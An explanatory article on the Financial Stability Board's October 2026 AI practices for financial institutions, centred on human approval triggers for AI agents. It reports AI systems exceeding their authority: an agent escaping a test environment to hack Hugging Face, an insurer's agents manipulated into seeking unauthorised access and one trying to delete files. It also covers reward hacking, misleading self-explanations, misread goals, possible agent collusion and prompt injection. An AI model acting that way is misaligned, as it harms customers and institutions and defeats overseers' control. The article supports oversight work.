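# The Financial Stability Board's October 2026 call for human oversight of AI agents in banks

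## What the Financial Stability Board is and how banks use AI agents

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, a final report with 12 voluntary recommendations for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. The FSB asked them to keep effective human oversight of the AI they use. It also strengthened its earlier advice on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human involvement. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), institutions should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval.

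### The Financial Stability Board

The leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, set up the FSB in April 2009, after a banking crisis spread between countries faster than national regulators could respond. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, as well as international institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the committees that write global rules for banking, insurance and securities markets. A secretariat in Basel supports them.

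Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB, which reports to the G20. In August 2026 he warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. By October the FSB was highlighting AI as a risk alongside private credit and volatile government bonds, as Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* three days before the final report came out.

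A national supervisor, meaning a public authority that oversees financial institutions, can license banks, send examiners into their offices, fine them, and stop them from taking on new business. The FSB can do none of this, and under its charter its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, even for its own members. Its influence comes from its members, because the officials who agree on a text at the FSB also run the authorities that license and fine banks. Bailey, for example, runs the Bank of England, which supervises British banks.

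The FSB wrote in the 10 June 2026 consultation version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that the practices were "not intended to establish an international standard". The final report kept that status. Institutions can adapt the practices to their size, complexity and exposure to AI, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Reuters calls the FSB a global standard setter, which is fair for much of its work but misleading for these practices.

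### From predictive models to agents

Banks used AI long before chatbots, mostly predictive machine learning. Developers give a program past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions reliably match those outcomes. It then scores new cases. In the June draft, the FSB describes a large regional bank whose models flagged over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The models only produced alerts, so staff still had to contact the businesses and work out new repayment schedules. The case study does not include the number of healthy businesses the models flagged by mistake.

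A large language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It produces summaries, answers and computer code by repeating this prediction many times. Generative AI is the wider family of models that create new content, including text, images, sound and video. Most financial firms do not train such models from scratch. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, 63% of financial firms said they ran internal workflows on models from outside companies (*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 2026).

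The June draft also describes a medium-sized bank that built a generative AI assistant to extract figures from a business's financial documents and draft the credit proposal. The assistant cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The FSB puts its accuracy in extracting figures at "over 80%", so nearly one figure in five could be wrong. The time saved is only worthwhile if the credit officer who reads the draft catches the errors.

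An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search of the payments database or a command that issues a refund. The model writes the next step. If that step requests a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes another step. The loop continues until the model returns a final result or the program stops it. A prediction error that would make a chatbot display a wrong sentence can therefore make an agent send a wrong payment. But every request the model makes to the bank's systems passes through ordinary software, which the bank can program to wait for a person's approval.

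### One agent and a disputed payment

In an invented example, a customer reports through her bank's app that she does not recognise a $180 hotel charge. The agent's goal is to settle the claim under the bank's card policy. It writes out a plan in text to find the payment, compare it with her past spending, look up other disputes about the hotel, and then approve or refuse a refund.

The agent finds the charge and no sign of travel in the spending history. It also finds that eleven more customers have complained about the same hotel that morning, which its plan did not allow for. A fixed script would refund one customer and close the case. The agent revises its plan, issues the refund, and then requests a block on all payments from the bank's customers to that hotel. The block may be right, or it may cut off an honest business because of a billing error. Either way, it is a much larger act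 than anyone had in mind when the complaint arrived.

A person could step in at several points. Before launch, staff choose which tools the agent can use, and an agent without a blocking tool cannot block anyone. Once the agent is running, a reviewer, the employee who checks or approves what the system does, could read its plan before it calls any tool. The software could also run database searches without approval, since they change nothing, but hold a refund or block until the reviewer agrees. Or the reviewer could read a sample of closed cases the next day, which takes the least work but would be too late to change the outcome in the hotel case.

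The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has names for these degrees of independence. Under "human support", the AI recommends the refund and an employee decides. With a human "in the loop", the AI acts but needs approval. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself but a person can intervene, and with a human "out of the loop", it is fully autonomous. One agent can operate at different levels for different actions, as it probably should in the hotel case.

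The FSB's June draft describes a large internationally active bank that uses one such checkpoint. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day across card payments, online payments and digital banking channels. In three months, its staff built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns, grades their severity and proposes detection rules. The bank's fraud analysts review every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to reduce what the bank loses to fraud. Over the first six months of financial year 2026, those losses were down by more than a fifth on a year earlier.

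The agent's share of that fall is hard to determine because fraud losses change for many reasons and a year-on-year comparison has no control group. The case study also omits the number of proposed rules that the analysts rejected, which would give some idea of how much difference the checkpoint makes.

### How banks talk about risk

How much checking an agent needs depends on what it can do and whom it can affect. Bank risk managers have standard terms for discussing this. Materiality is how much an AI use matters to the institution's viability, critical operations and legal duties. Risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk the institution's board is willing to take. The three lines of defence are the business units that run an activity and are responsible for its risks, an independent risk function that sets limits and challenges those units, and the internal auditors who check the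 work of both.

In the hotel example, the card department would own the agent, the risk function could object to the blocking tool, and the auditors might later test whether reviewers had read what they approved. Materiality depends on scale as well as on each decision. One $180 refund is immaterial to a large bank, but an agent that settles every dispute the bank receives could cause it to break consumer law many times a day.

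### How far banks have adopted agents

Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported that 52% of financial-sector respondents to the Cambridge survey said they were actively adopting agents. The figure, which circulated with the June draft, does not show that half of all banks now run on agents.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 203 fintechs (technology-based finance companies, many of them small) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. A firm counted as an active adopter if it placed itself at the piloting, scaling or transforming stage, so a single trial was enough. Of all respondents, 52% were active adopters, with 29% at the piloting stage and 23% further along.

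Among traditional institutions, 45% had at least begun piloting agents, compared with 57% of fintechs. Of the 66 institutions in that 45%, 34 were still piloting agents and 32 had moved past the pilot stage. The traditional group includes insurers and asset managers as well as banks. Only 49 of the 352 firms in the sample employ more than 5,000 people, which matters because the G20 created the FSB to prevent events like the failure of a very large bank.

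The survey's figure could be too high or too low. Participation was voluntary, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance itself warns that firms more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the figure. The answers are also unverified self-assessments. But firms with 50 or more employees reported more use of agents than smaller firms did (57% against 47%), so a sample with more big institutions might have produced a higher figure. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

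The closest available check on the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's figures is a 2026 survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, which the Centre cites. Nvidia found that 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agents and 21% had put them into production. Nvidia has an interest in high numbers because it sells the hardware that agents run on, but its 21% is close to Cambridge's 23%. Roughly a fifth of the surveyed firms seem to have had agents in working use around the start of 2026. The share has probably risen since then. Reuters reported in October that growing interest among financial institutions was one of the FSB's reasons for firmer advice on agents.

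Most of this use does not involve decisions that could cause a bank to fail. Firms use agents in fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, Reuters reported in June. The FSB found that banks remain more cautious about using any kind of AI in core financial decisions. It saw little evidence of generative AI trading fully on its own, although some institutions are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare trade instructions.

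All these figures depend on firms meaning the same thing by "agent", which reporters who cover bank risk doubted in October 2026. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised readers of the trade publication Risk.net to treat claims of AI adoption sceptically, because the industry had no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment. The Cambridge data support their point about returns, with 55% of financial firms and 76% of large institutions finding the value of AI difficult to measure.

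One difficulty in defining AI agents is separating them from older software. For years banks have used robotic process automation, programs that repeat a fixed sequence of clicks and entries. One speaker in Global Finance's *AI In Finance* sees only a fine line between "true agentic AI" and either these programs or a simple agent. The Banking Scene, an industry site, has a stricter test, under which the system must have some freedom to select its own tools. If someone has fixed every step and tool choice in advance, it is closer to ordinary automation.

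The hotel agent passes this test. Blue Buddy, an assistant at BBVA Peru that Global Finance presents as agentic, is harder to classify. It searches product manuals, regulations and descriptions of the bank's processes, and writes an answer that a person can ignore. A bank with an assistant like Blue Buddy and a bank whose agent can block a merchant could give the same answer in a survey, but a rule about when to stop for approval matters far more to the second bank.

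Banks that do launch agents often supervise them closely. The research firm Evident concluded that banks were promising more than they delivered, according to Finadium's *Evident*, and found that even BNY and Capital One, two large American banks, keep humans in the loop at every step. Bank executives gave Evident several reasons for going slowly. One said the risk team was already busy stopping employees from giving AI too much access to sensitive data or clients' money. Another struggled to understand why agents act as they do, a problem that grows with the complexity of the task and would be awkward to explain to a regulator. A third cited the work of connecting agents to the bank's interfaces and mainframes, though engineers can solve that problem in time.

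## What the October 2026 report says and how it changed from the draft

### From draft to final report

The FSB assessed how AI might affect financial stability in 2017 and 2024. The 2026 project was its first attempt to turn that work into practical guidance, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve chairs the FSB committee in charge of the project, the Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation. Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the committee's workstream on AI.

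The FSB published the draft on 10 June 2026 and gave the public six weeks, until 22 July, to comment. A June statement in FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) attributed the "accelerated timeframe" to the pace of change in AI. It also described the final report as "a US G20 deliverable", meaning work due while the United States holds the G20 presidency. G20 finance ministers and central bank governors were to receive the final report in October, and the FSB published it on 15 October, twelve weeks after comments closed.

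The FSB (2026) asked the public seven questions on its consultation page. Most were general, such as whether the practices were clear and the case studies useful. AI agents were named in only one, which was about whether the draft struck the right balance between the risks of all AI and those of newer forms. None was about human approval, so anyone who wanted firmer advice on it had to raise it in answer to a broader question.

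### The 12 practices

The FSB kept the structure of the June draft. It had only twelve weeks to read more than 120 responses and agree on a new text among its members. The practices that DIGIT lists from the final report cover the same 12 subjects as the draft, in the same order. The first four concern governance of the whole organisation, and the other eight concern managing each AI use, from choosing a model to everyday operation.

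| No. | Practice | What the FSB asks institutions to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic direction and oversight | Keep AI adoption in line with the business strategy and risk appetite, under the eye of senior leaders |
| 2 | Governance and accountability | Decide who is responsible for AI and its risks |
| 3 | AI risk management | Add AI to the existing risk framework, and keep records of where the institution uses it |
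| 4 | Organisational adaptability | Update rules, skills and controls as the technology changes |
| 5 | Risk assessment | Assess the materiality and risk of each use before launch and throughout its life |
| 6 | Technology selection | Choose a model or system that suits the task, the technical needs and the risk |
| 7 | Data governance | Keep the data for training, testing and operation accurate, complete and secure |
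| 8 | Explainability and transparency | Understand how a system produces its results, and add controls where that is difficult |
| 9 | Performance management | Test each system and keep monitoring it |
| 10 | Human oversight | Supervise each use as closely as its risk, complexity and autonomy require |
| 11 | Cyber and ICT security | Prepare for attacks that exploit or use AI, and share information about them |
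| 12 | Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on outside AI providers, and plan for disruption |

The list of practices follows the life of an AI system and is not a ranking. Human oversight comes late in it, and its section in the June draft fills about three of the roughly fifty pages of main text. A bank could hardly carry out practice 10 without several of the others.

In the invented hotel dispute, the card department's agent refunded a customer and then asked to block all payments to the hotel. Under practice 3, the bank would have a record that the department runs this agent. It would assess how much harm the agent could do under practice 5, and decide who is responsible for the agent under practice 2. The bank would need all three before it could sensibly decide how many of the agent's actions a reviewer should check.

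In the draft, the FSB suggests that where staff cannot tell how a system reached a result, institutions consider "compensating controls", meaning extra safeguards that make up for the weakness. Requiring a reviewer's approval is an obvious option, but it is a weaker substitute for explainability than it first appears. If nobody can tell why the agent wants to block the hotel, the reviewer will have to investigate the complaints from scratch or trust the agent.

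In the draft, the FSB ties the amount of oversight to an AI use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Agents tend to be autonomous, complex and hard to explain, even when the sums involved are small. An agent that settles minor card disputes could therefore need closer supervision than an older model that scores the same disputes and leaves the decision to staff.

### A voluntary menu for all financial institutions

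The practices are voluntary, so a bank that ignores practice 10 breaks no FSB rule. The FSB called the practices a "menu" in the draft, and it wrote in June that it did not mean to prescribe an approach or influence business decisions about adopting a particular AI technology.

The FSB warned in the draft that institutions that adopt the 12 practices must still meet local legal and regulatory requirements. This matters most for banks that operate in many countries, which cannot assume that adopting the practices at head office will satisfy every local regulator.

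The draft's practices cover "all types of financial institutions", including banks, insurers, asset managers, payment firms, exchanges and clearing houses. Few of these need every practice in full. The FSB expects more robust arrangements at institutions that are large, complex or closely connected to others, and wherever AI performs a critical function. Smaller institutions can use only the relevant practices or modify them.

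The same principle, which regulators call proportionality, applies to individual uses. A very large bank can apply light oversight to an internal assistant that searches product manuals. A small lender that lets an agent approve loans has a weaker case for light oversight, because lending is its main business and a bad agent could cause it to fail. Small size is therefore not a general exemption, although I expect some institutions to treat it as one.

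The FSB wrote in June that boards and senior managers were "strongly encouraged" to refer to the practices, which is firmer than "menu" suggests. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, predicts that the nonbinding practices will influence supervisors. It advises institutions to compare their own governance with the practices and keep a central inventory of their AI.

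Another law firm, Orrick (2026), noted that the FSB did not develop the draft's practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, although the FSB thought some practices would help. Practice 11, on cyber security, is the clearest example, since the draft mentions models that can find security flaws and write working attacks on their own. The risks of frontier models are hard to separate from those of agents, because a bank may well build an agent on another company's frontier model.

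### What changed for AI agents

The FSB's June draft had already advised setting boundaries on what agents can do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds, according to a Reuters story carried by GMA Network. The FSB was concerned that an agent could stray from the firm's intentions before staff noticed or could step in.

In October the FSB added a call for risk-based triggers and for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. This advice is stronger than the draft's, as Reuters reported, but the two texts differ less than readers might infer from the headlines.

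In the hotel example, a $180 refund would fall below any sensible payment threshold, and a block on a merchant is not a payment, so a bank that copied only the example in the June draft would have let both actions through. The draft's broader phrase, "high-risk actions", could include the block, but a bank could have endorsed that phrase without deciding which actions it meant. The main effect of the October advice is to remove this room for vagueness, because to set a trigger, staff have to write down the condition in advance, precisely enough for software to apply.

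The call for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses adds less to the June draft, which already tied human oversight to materiality and risk. A bank that followed the draft would have supervised its riskiest agents most closely. The October report explicitly applies this general principle to agents, where a bank might otherwise have overlooked it.

The FSB also removed its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now stresses that agents do not reason like people. DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on documentation, transparency and third-party risks.

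Reuters reported three reasons for the stronger advice: feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The third reason cannot explain much by itself, because the FSB had already described agents as "a distinct challenge for human oversight" in June. The feedback was new, and growing interest is a plausible reason, though four months is a short time for it to change the case for a safeguard.

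In July, the month the consultation closed, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters lists this among the incidents that raised policymakers' concerns, but doesn't give it as one of the FSB's reasons. The incident probably still made it easier to agree on a firmer text.

### What respondents asked for

The FSB (2026) published more than 120 responses. Respondents included JPMorgan Chase, UBS, the American Bankers Association, the Japanese Bankers Association and the Bank of Russia. AI Standards Lab and MLCommons, which work on AI standards and testing, also responded, as did 17 individuals and many consultancies and technology vendors. Some of the vendors sell controls that stricter guidance would encourage banks to buy, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps in the draft.

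The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, sent its *Response to Consultation* to Bowman and Ho the day before the deadline. GFMA broadly agreed with the FSB's account of benefits and risks. It mainly asked that the final report remain "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral", and that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules.

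The association got most of what it asked for, since the practices stayed voluntary and adaptable. But the FSB cannot promise what national authorities will do with its text, and the new advice on agents is in tension with technology neutrality, the idea that the same principles should apply whatever kind of AI a firm uses. The FSB had the better argument on this point, because a model that only scores loan applications takes no actions, so there is nothing to approve. Guidance that ignored this difference would be neutral but not very useful.

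Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found the draft's 12 practices comprehensive and generally clear. But it argued that heavy spending on AI could crowd out lending and investment elsewhere in the economy, and that households could end up paying for data centres through their energy bills. It accepted that the practices could not solve these problems and asked the FSB only to acknowledge them in its overview. The revisions that DIGIT reports do not include such an acknowledgement.

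Several respondents disagreed about how well the FSB had described the risks inside institutions. The consultancy Moorhouse's *Response to Consultation* called the draft's account of the benefits accurate. RGP, another consultancy, called the discussion of risks "far thinner" than the discussion of benefits in its own *Response to Consultation*. Each discussion takes up roughly six pages of the draft, but RGP objected that detailed case studies support the benefits, while the risks are mostly general bullet points that readers must interpret for themselves.

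RGP and GFMA also responded differently to the FSB's statement in the draft that a firm might run a risk by not adopting AI, for instance because it would be worse at catching fraud. GFMA welcomed this as balance, while RGP objected that the FSB raised the point in its introduction but didn't develop it. Both can be right, and a bank's board would learn little from the passage about when holding back on AI becomes risky.

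Other letters dealt with evidence. Andrew Devin, who responded as an individual, thought the FSB had identified the main categories of risk, but asked whether it should also specify what evidence an institution needs so that others can later verify and reconstruct a decision made with AI. EthicAI, an independent assessor, wrote in its *Response to Consultation* that, in its experience, organisations' statements about their AI do not always match what an assessor observes. EthicAI has a commercial interest in more assessments, but the problem is real for any voluntary guidance.

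The added material on documentation and transparency partly meets Devin's request. Practice 3, as DIGIT summarises it, calls for "appropriate documentation, assessments and records of AI use". A bank could satisfy that with a good inventory of its agents and still be unable to show why one of them blocked a hotel on a particular morning. The 12 practices in DIGIT's list also don't include a general call for outside assessment, which would have answered EthicAI more directly.

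Foveal Risk Advisory wanted the FSB to work on definitions and coordination before finalising the practices. It also pointed to a gap in the draft on access to data. An agent that manages a customer's money across several banks needs a legal right to reach the accounts, and Foveal argued that neither of the two most important jurisdictions had stable rules for this. In the European Union, negotiators reached political agreement on new payment laws only in April 2026. Practice 7 covers the quality and security of data, not who may obtain it. Only legislators and national regulators can fix the problem, though the FSB could have discussed it.

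An individual respondent, Chipo P, made the sharpest criticism of the advice on agents, arguing that the FSB had not addressed the boundary between an agent and the live systems it can operate. The letter cited a June 2026 breach at Meta in which attackers got what they wanted from a customer support agent by talking to it, without hacking the model or the computers it ran on.

The criticism is slightly too strong, since the June draft did include boundaries on what agents can do, but it is fair to say that the draft lacked detail. The October triggers only partly address this. If the instruction to seek approval appears only in the text the agent reads, an attacker may be able to persuade the agent to ignore it. The bank's payment system therefore has to refuse any request that lacks a required approval.

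## How AI agents can go wrong inside a bank

Many of the failures that worry the FSB can happen without an attacker, unlike the Meta breach. In the June draft, the FSB describes agents that exceed their authority, make mistakes, expose data, disrupt the systems they connect to, and interact with each other in ways nobody planned. According to DIGIT, the FSB also warned in its final October report that agents could act unpredictably, take unauthorised actions or disrupt connected infrastructure.

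The harm from any of these failures depends heavily on what the agent can access. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, notes that agents act under delegated authority, so access and controls matter as well as the model's capability.

### Unauthorised actions

An agent can exceed its authority by acting on new information. The FSB notes in the draft that agents can set or change their own objectives in response to what they find as they work. In the invented card dispute, the bank gave the agent one customer's claim to settle. The eleven other complaints then led it to adopt a second objective, protecting other customers, and to request a block on the hotel. Because the agent had a blocking tool, the bank's software received a valid request from a valid user. The failure occurred because the agent's software permissions were broader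 than the authority staff thought they had given it.

This gap also makes the problem easy to miss. Security tools look for intruders and failed logins, and this case would involve neither. The first sign of trouble might be a phone call from the hotel. By then, the FSB warns, the action may be difficult or impossible to undo. The bank can lift the block in seconds, but the hotel would still have lost a weekend of bookings.

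Some unauthorised actions would also be illegal. An agent that chases overdue loans might start messaging borrowers late at night, when the law forbids it, because it found that they reply more often then. Its results would look good, so the bank might not notice the problem until a borrower complained.

Attackers can make an agent cross the same boundaries. The FSB's list of attacks includes prompt injection and jailbreaking, which can make a model bypass its safeguards, and memory poisoning, which influences an agent's behaviour over time. Memory poisoning may be the hardest to notice, because the behaviour can change so gradually that no single day's work looks odd.

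The FSB added a real case to its final report. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT describes only attempts, so other controls may have stopped them. It also does not give the number of tests, so the case shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. The attempted deletion is more alarming because an insurer can cut off an agent that opens the wrong file, but needs a good backup to recover deleted files.

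Regulators are also considering incidents outside finance, such as the OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had led to unauthorised activity against other organisations' systems. A card-dispute agent has a much lower-risk job than a model in a cybersecurity test, so these incidents are better evidence of what a capable model can do when a boundary fails than of how often a bank's agents will cross one.

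### Mistakes and misread goals

An agent can also do the wrong thing while staying within its authority. The FSB attributes such errors to causes including insufficient information, unclear instructions and goals that do not match what the institution wants.

AI agents most often go wrong because they lack information. Suppose a hotel changes the company name that appears on card statements, and the bank's agent cannot see the hotel's notice about it. Customers who stayed there no longer recognise the charge, and the agent refunds them all. Each refund is reasonable given the information the agent has. The bank may discover the mistake only weeks later, when the hotel contests the refunds.

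Misread goals are harder to detect. In its final report, quoted by Reuters, the FSB wrote that firms should recognise that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". A manager who tells an agent to clear the backlog of disputes by Friday presumably wants it to investigate them quickly. But the agent could also clear the backlog by refusing every claim that lacks a receipt, and either approach would leave no open cases on Friday.

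No alert would go off, because nothing has broken. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion piece in the trade newspaper American Banker, Galletti (2026) argues that an agent that takes an unexpected action in pursuit of an assigned goal can create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot in real time. The problems can then compound as the agent keeps working in the bank's systems. In the backlog example, other programs might treat the refused claims as settled facts, and one could start charging interest on the disputed amounts.

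A related problem, reward hacking, begins in training. Developers often train a model by scoring its behaviour with a formula, called a reward function, and adjusting the model towards whatever scores well. The model may then find a loophole that raises its score without achieving the intended goal. A bank could cause this itself if it trained an agent to close cases without a follow-up complaint, because the agent might score very well by sending customers long letters that discourage them from complaining again.

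Reward hacking can go unnoticed because the number that managers watch improves while the service gets worse. Banks can detect it by tracking something that is not part of the agent's score. For the dispute agent, the bank could ask a random sample of customers whether the outcome was right, including those who gave up on their disputes.

The agent's explanation of its work may not help much either. In one of the draft's examples, an insurer asks a language model to show how it reached a result, but takes into account research showing that a model may describe one set of steps while using another. A reviewer checking a refund could read a sensible explanation that had little to do with the real cause.

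### How errors add up over a long task

The FSB points out in the draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error at any of them.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of getting each step of a 300-step task wrong. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 0.999^300, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one error.

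For an error rate *p* and *n* steps, the general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It gives the following chances of at least one error:

| Error rate per step | 30 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any error in a 300-step task below 1%, an agent must make no more than about one error in every 30,000 steps. Few people work that accurately, but a person handling a dispute usually takes far fewer steps and may notice when something looks strange.

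The rates in the table are illustrative, and the assumption of independence leaves out a lot. Agents can catch some of their own errors. For example, an agent that gets no search results because it entered the wrong date can notice and search again. If the agent and the software around it caught and corrected 80% of errors, the chance of an uncorrected error in the 300-step task would fall from 26% to about 6%. Many of the remaining errors would be harmless, such as an unnecessary search. But searches and drafts are much easier to correct than payments, which may be impossible to recover.

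Errors also cluster. Misreading a claim at step 3 may cause an agent to get the next nine steps wrong. If errors always came in groups of ten and the average rate stayed at 0.1%, only about 3% of the 300-step tasks would contain any, but each of those would contain ten or more. These errors could be harder to catch than a single stray error, because the wrong steps would be consistent with each other.

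An employee who misreads a form usually harms one customer, but an agent that misreads a particular layout could make the same mistake on every form that uses it. An average error rate hides this, since 0.1% could mean scattered mistakes or one group of customers whom the bank always treats wrongly.

Some banks are nevertheless moving towards longer tasks. The Asian Banker reported that Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, had spoken publicly about plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can run autonomously for hours. He added that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use, citing security. Longer runs plausibly worsen both security risks and accumulated error, because the agent reads more material that an attacker could have tampered with and has more chances to make a mistake.

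### Exposed and altered data

An agent needs data to do its job, and a bank's data includes customer details, trade secrets and internal messages. The FSB warns that an agent may fail to recognise that some of this is sensitive. For example, when the hotel agent writes to the customer to explain her refund, it might name other people who complained that morning, whose names it had good reason to read but should not share.

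The bank's systems would run normally after such a letter, so staff might learn of the leak only if a recipient reported it. An attacker who extracted the same names would have good reason to keep quiet, and in either case the bank could not take the information back.

When a bank sends customer data to a third-party provider's model, the data leaves the bank's own systems. The FSB warns in the draft that third-party AI systems may inadvertently disclose confidential data, and that providers could use it for unauthorised purposes. The bank may have no way to detect either problem.

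The FSB's warning also covers agents that alter data. Altered data gets less attention than leaks but could cost a bank more. If an agent overwrites a customer's correct address with an old one, no data leaves the bank, but every later letter goes to the wrong house, and anyone who checks the record will find an address that looks valid. The bank will base more decisions on the error the longer it lasts.

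### Disrupted systems

Agents work by connecting to databases, other agents and application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests. The FSB warns that an agent can disrupt any of these if it malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it.

An AI agent can overload a bank's systems even when each of its requests is harmless. Suppose the payments database responds slowly, and an agent handling disputes treats each delay as a failure and tries again. If the agent is handling thousands of disputes at once, the repeated requests slow the database further, causing more delays and more retries, until the bank's branches cannot look up payments either.

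The people who first see this problem probably won't understand it until someone combines what different teams are seeing. The database team sees heavy traffic from an approved internal program, while the card department sees an agent that is busy and apparently working. Limiting the number of requests an agent can send per minute would be a fairly inexpensive way to prevent this kind of failure, whatever causes the agent to repeat itself.

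AI that writes software can cause disruption after a much longer delay. The FSB mentions defective AI-generated code as a threat to system availability and data integrity. One big international insurer in the draft used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025. A fault in code that runs only at the end of the financial year could go unnoticed for months, and by then few people would connect it with the AI that wrote the code.

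### Agents that interact

The FSB also warns that several agents may interact in unanticipated ways, even if each works as its designers intended. For example, the bank in the hotel example could have a second agent that gives each merchant a fraud score. If the first agent refunds a few of the hotel's customers, the second might respond by raising the hotel's fraud score. The first might then treat the higher score as new evidence against the hotel and grant refunds more readily, which would raise the score again.

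No new facts about the hotel have emerged, but each agent has treated the other's reaction as independent evidence. A reviewer who checked either agent alone would find that its decision was reasonable given the information it had, so the bank would need to examine both agents' records together to find the loop.

Testing every combination of agents becomes impractical as their number grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, not counting larger groups. In the draft, the FSB suggests that institutions test how agents interact before and after deployment, and limit each agent's contact with other agents until the institution is confident that the contact is safe. The limit seems more useful, because a bank does not have to test connections it has removed. Loops could also form between agents at different banks, which no single bank could test for by itself.

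The FSB also warns that agents may collude, for instance by deleting code, spreading disinformation or flooding a system with traffic. It reports no case of this at a bank. Accidental loops deserve more of a bank's attention for now because they require only two agents that read each other's output.

### The FSB's example of an agent with a language model

An annex to the FSB's June draft gives a short example in which a financial institution starts using an agent for some operational tasks. The agent can carry out a small, well-defined set of steps, and the institution pairs it with a separate language model that supplies information about which steps to take.

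The pairing makes a predictable system less predictable. A language model's output is partly random, so the same task may not produce the same advice twice. If the model invents something or makes a mistake, the agent could duplicate a task, do things in the wrong order or try to act outside its assigned area. In a bank, it might send a customer two replacement cards or close an account before moving the balance.

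The institution in the example bans the agent from all financial transactions until it has tested the agent further. In those tests, reviewers try to persuade the agent to exceed its limits. The institution also regularly monitors a sample of the agent's activities.

The ban is the strongest of these because it limits the damage whatever the language model writes. The tests are useful but can only find weaknesses that reviewers think to look for. Sampling finds rare errors slowly. If the agent duplicates one task in 1,000 and reviewers check 5% of tasks, the agent will complete 20,000 tasks on average before a duplicate appears in the sample. An ordinary program that compares each request with earlier ones could catch most duplicates immediately, so the institution would benefit from adding one.

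### Testing whether an agent is reliable

The FSB's draft uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for cases where a system can perform an operation but not consistently enough for a bank to depend on it. An agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time looks capable in a demonstration, but if its failures are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of completing ten such tasks correctly in a row.

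In another of the draft's examples, an institution looks for this gap by having staff repeatedly test a simple agent, at different times, on the full range of tasks it is allowed to do. Staff also try to force it into forbidden actions, such as gaining access to financial accounts, and collect reports from the people who work with it. Meanwhile, the institution keeps the agent away from financial accounts, customers and work subject to legal or regulatory requirements.

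Repeated testing is the right approach, but it takes more tests than most people would expect. An agent that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with about 95% confidence, the institution would need about 3,000 tests with no failures. Even those would cover only the kinds of cases tested, and the FSB warns that some errors may appear only once an agent is live.

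Test results also go out of date. The FSB notes that an outside provider may change the model behind its product without adequate notice. The bank's 3,000 good results would then be from the old model.

Tests of agents are also hard to score. The FSB calls the assessment of agents a live area of research, since testers have to judge both whether an agent reached its goal and whether it acted appropriately along the way. An agent handling a dispute, for example, could reach the right answer but act inappropriately by reading the accounts of 50 unrelated customers.

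The draft includes few results about reliability, and most come from simpler systems. At the medium-sized bank whose AI assistant drafts credit proposals, credit approvers rated more than 70% of the assistant's content as valuable reference material. The assistant also matched manual reviewers at finding inconsistencies and possible fraud in all test cases, but the FSB does not say how many cases there were.

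The assistant could extract nearly one figure in five incorrectly, which would be a serious problem for an agent. If each figure has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten figures in a proposal will be right only about 11% of the time. An approver can correct the errors before the bank lends any money, but an agent that acted directly on the same figures would usually rely on at least one wrong number.

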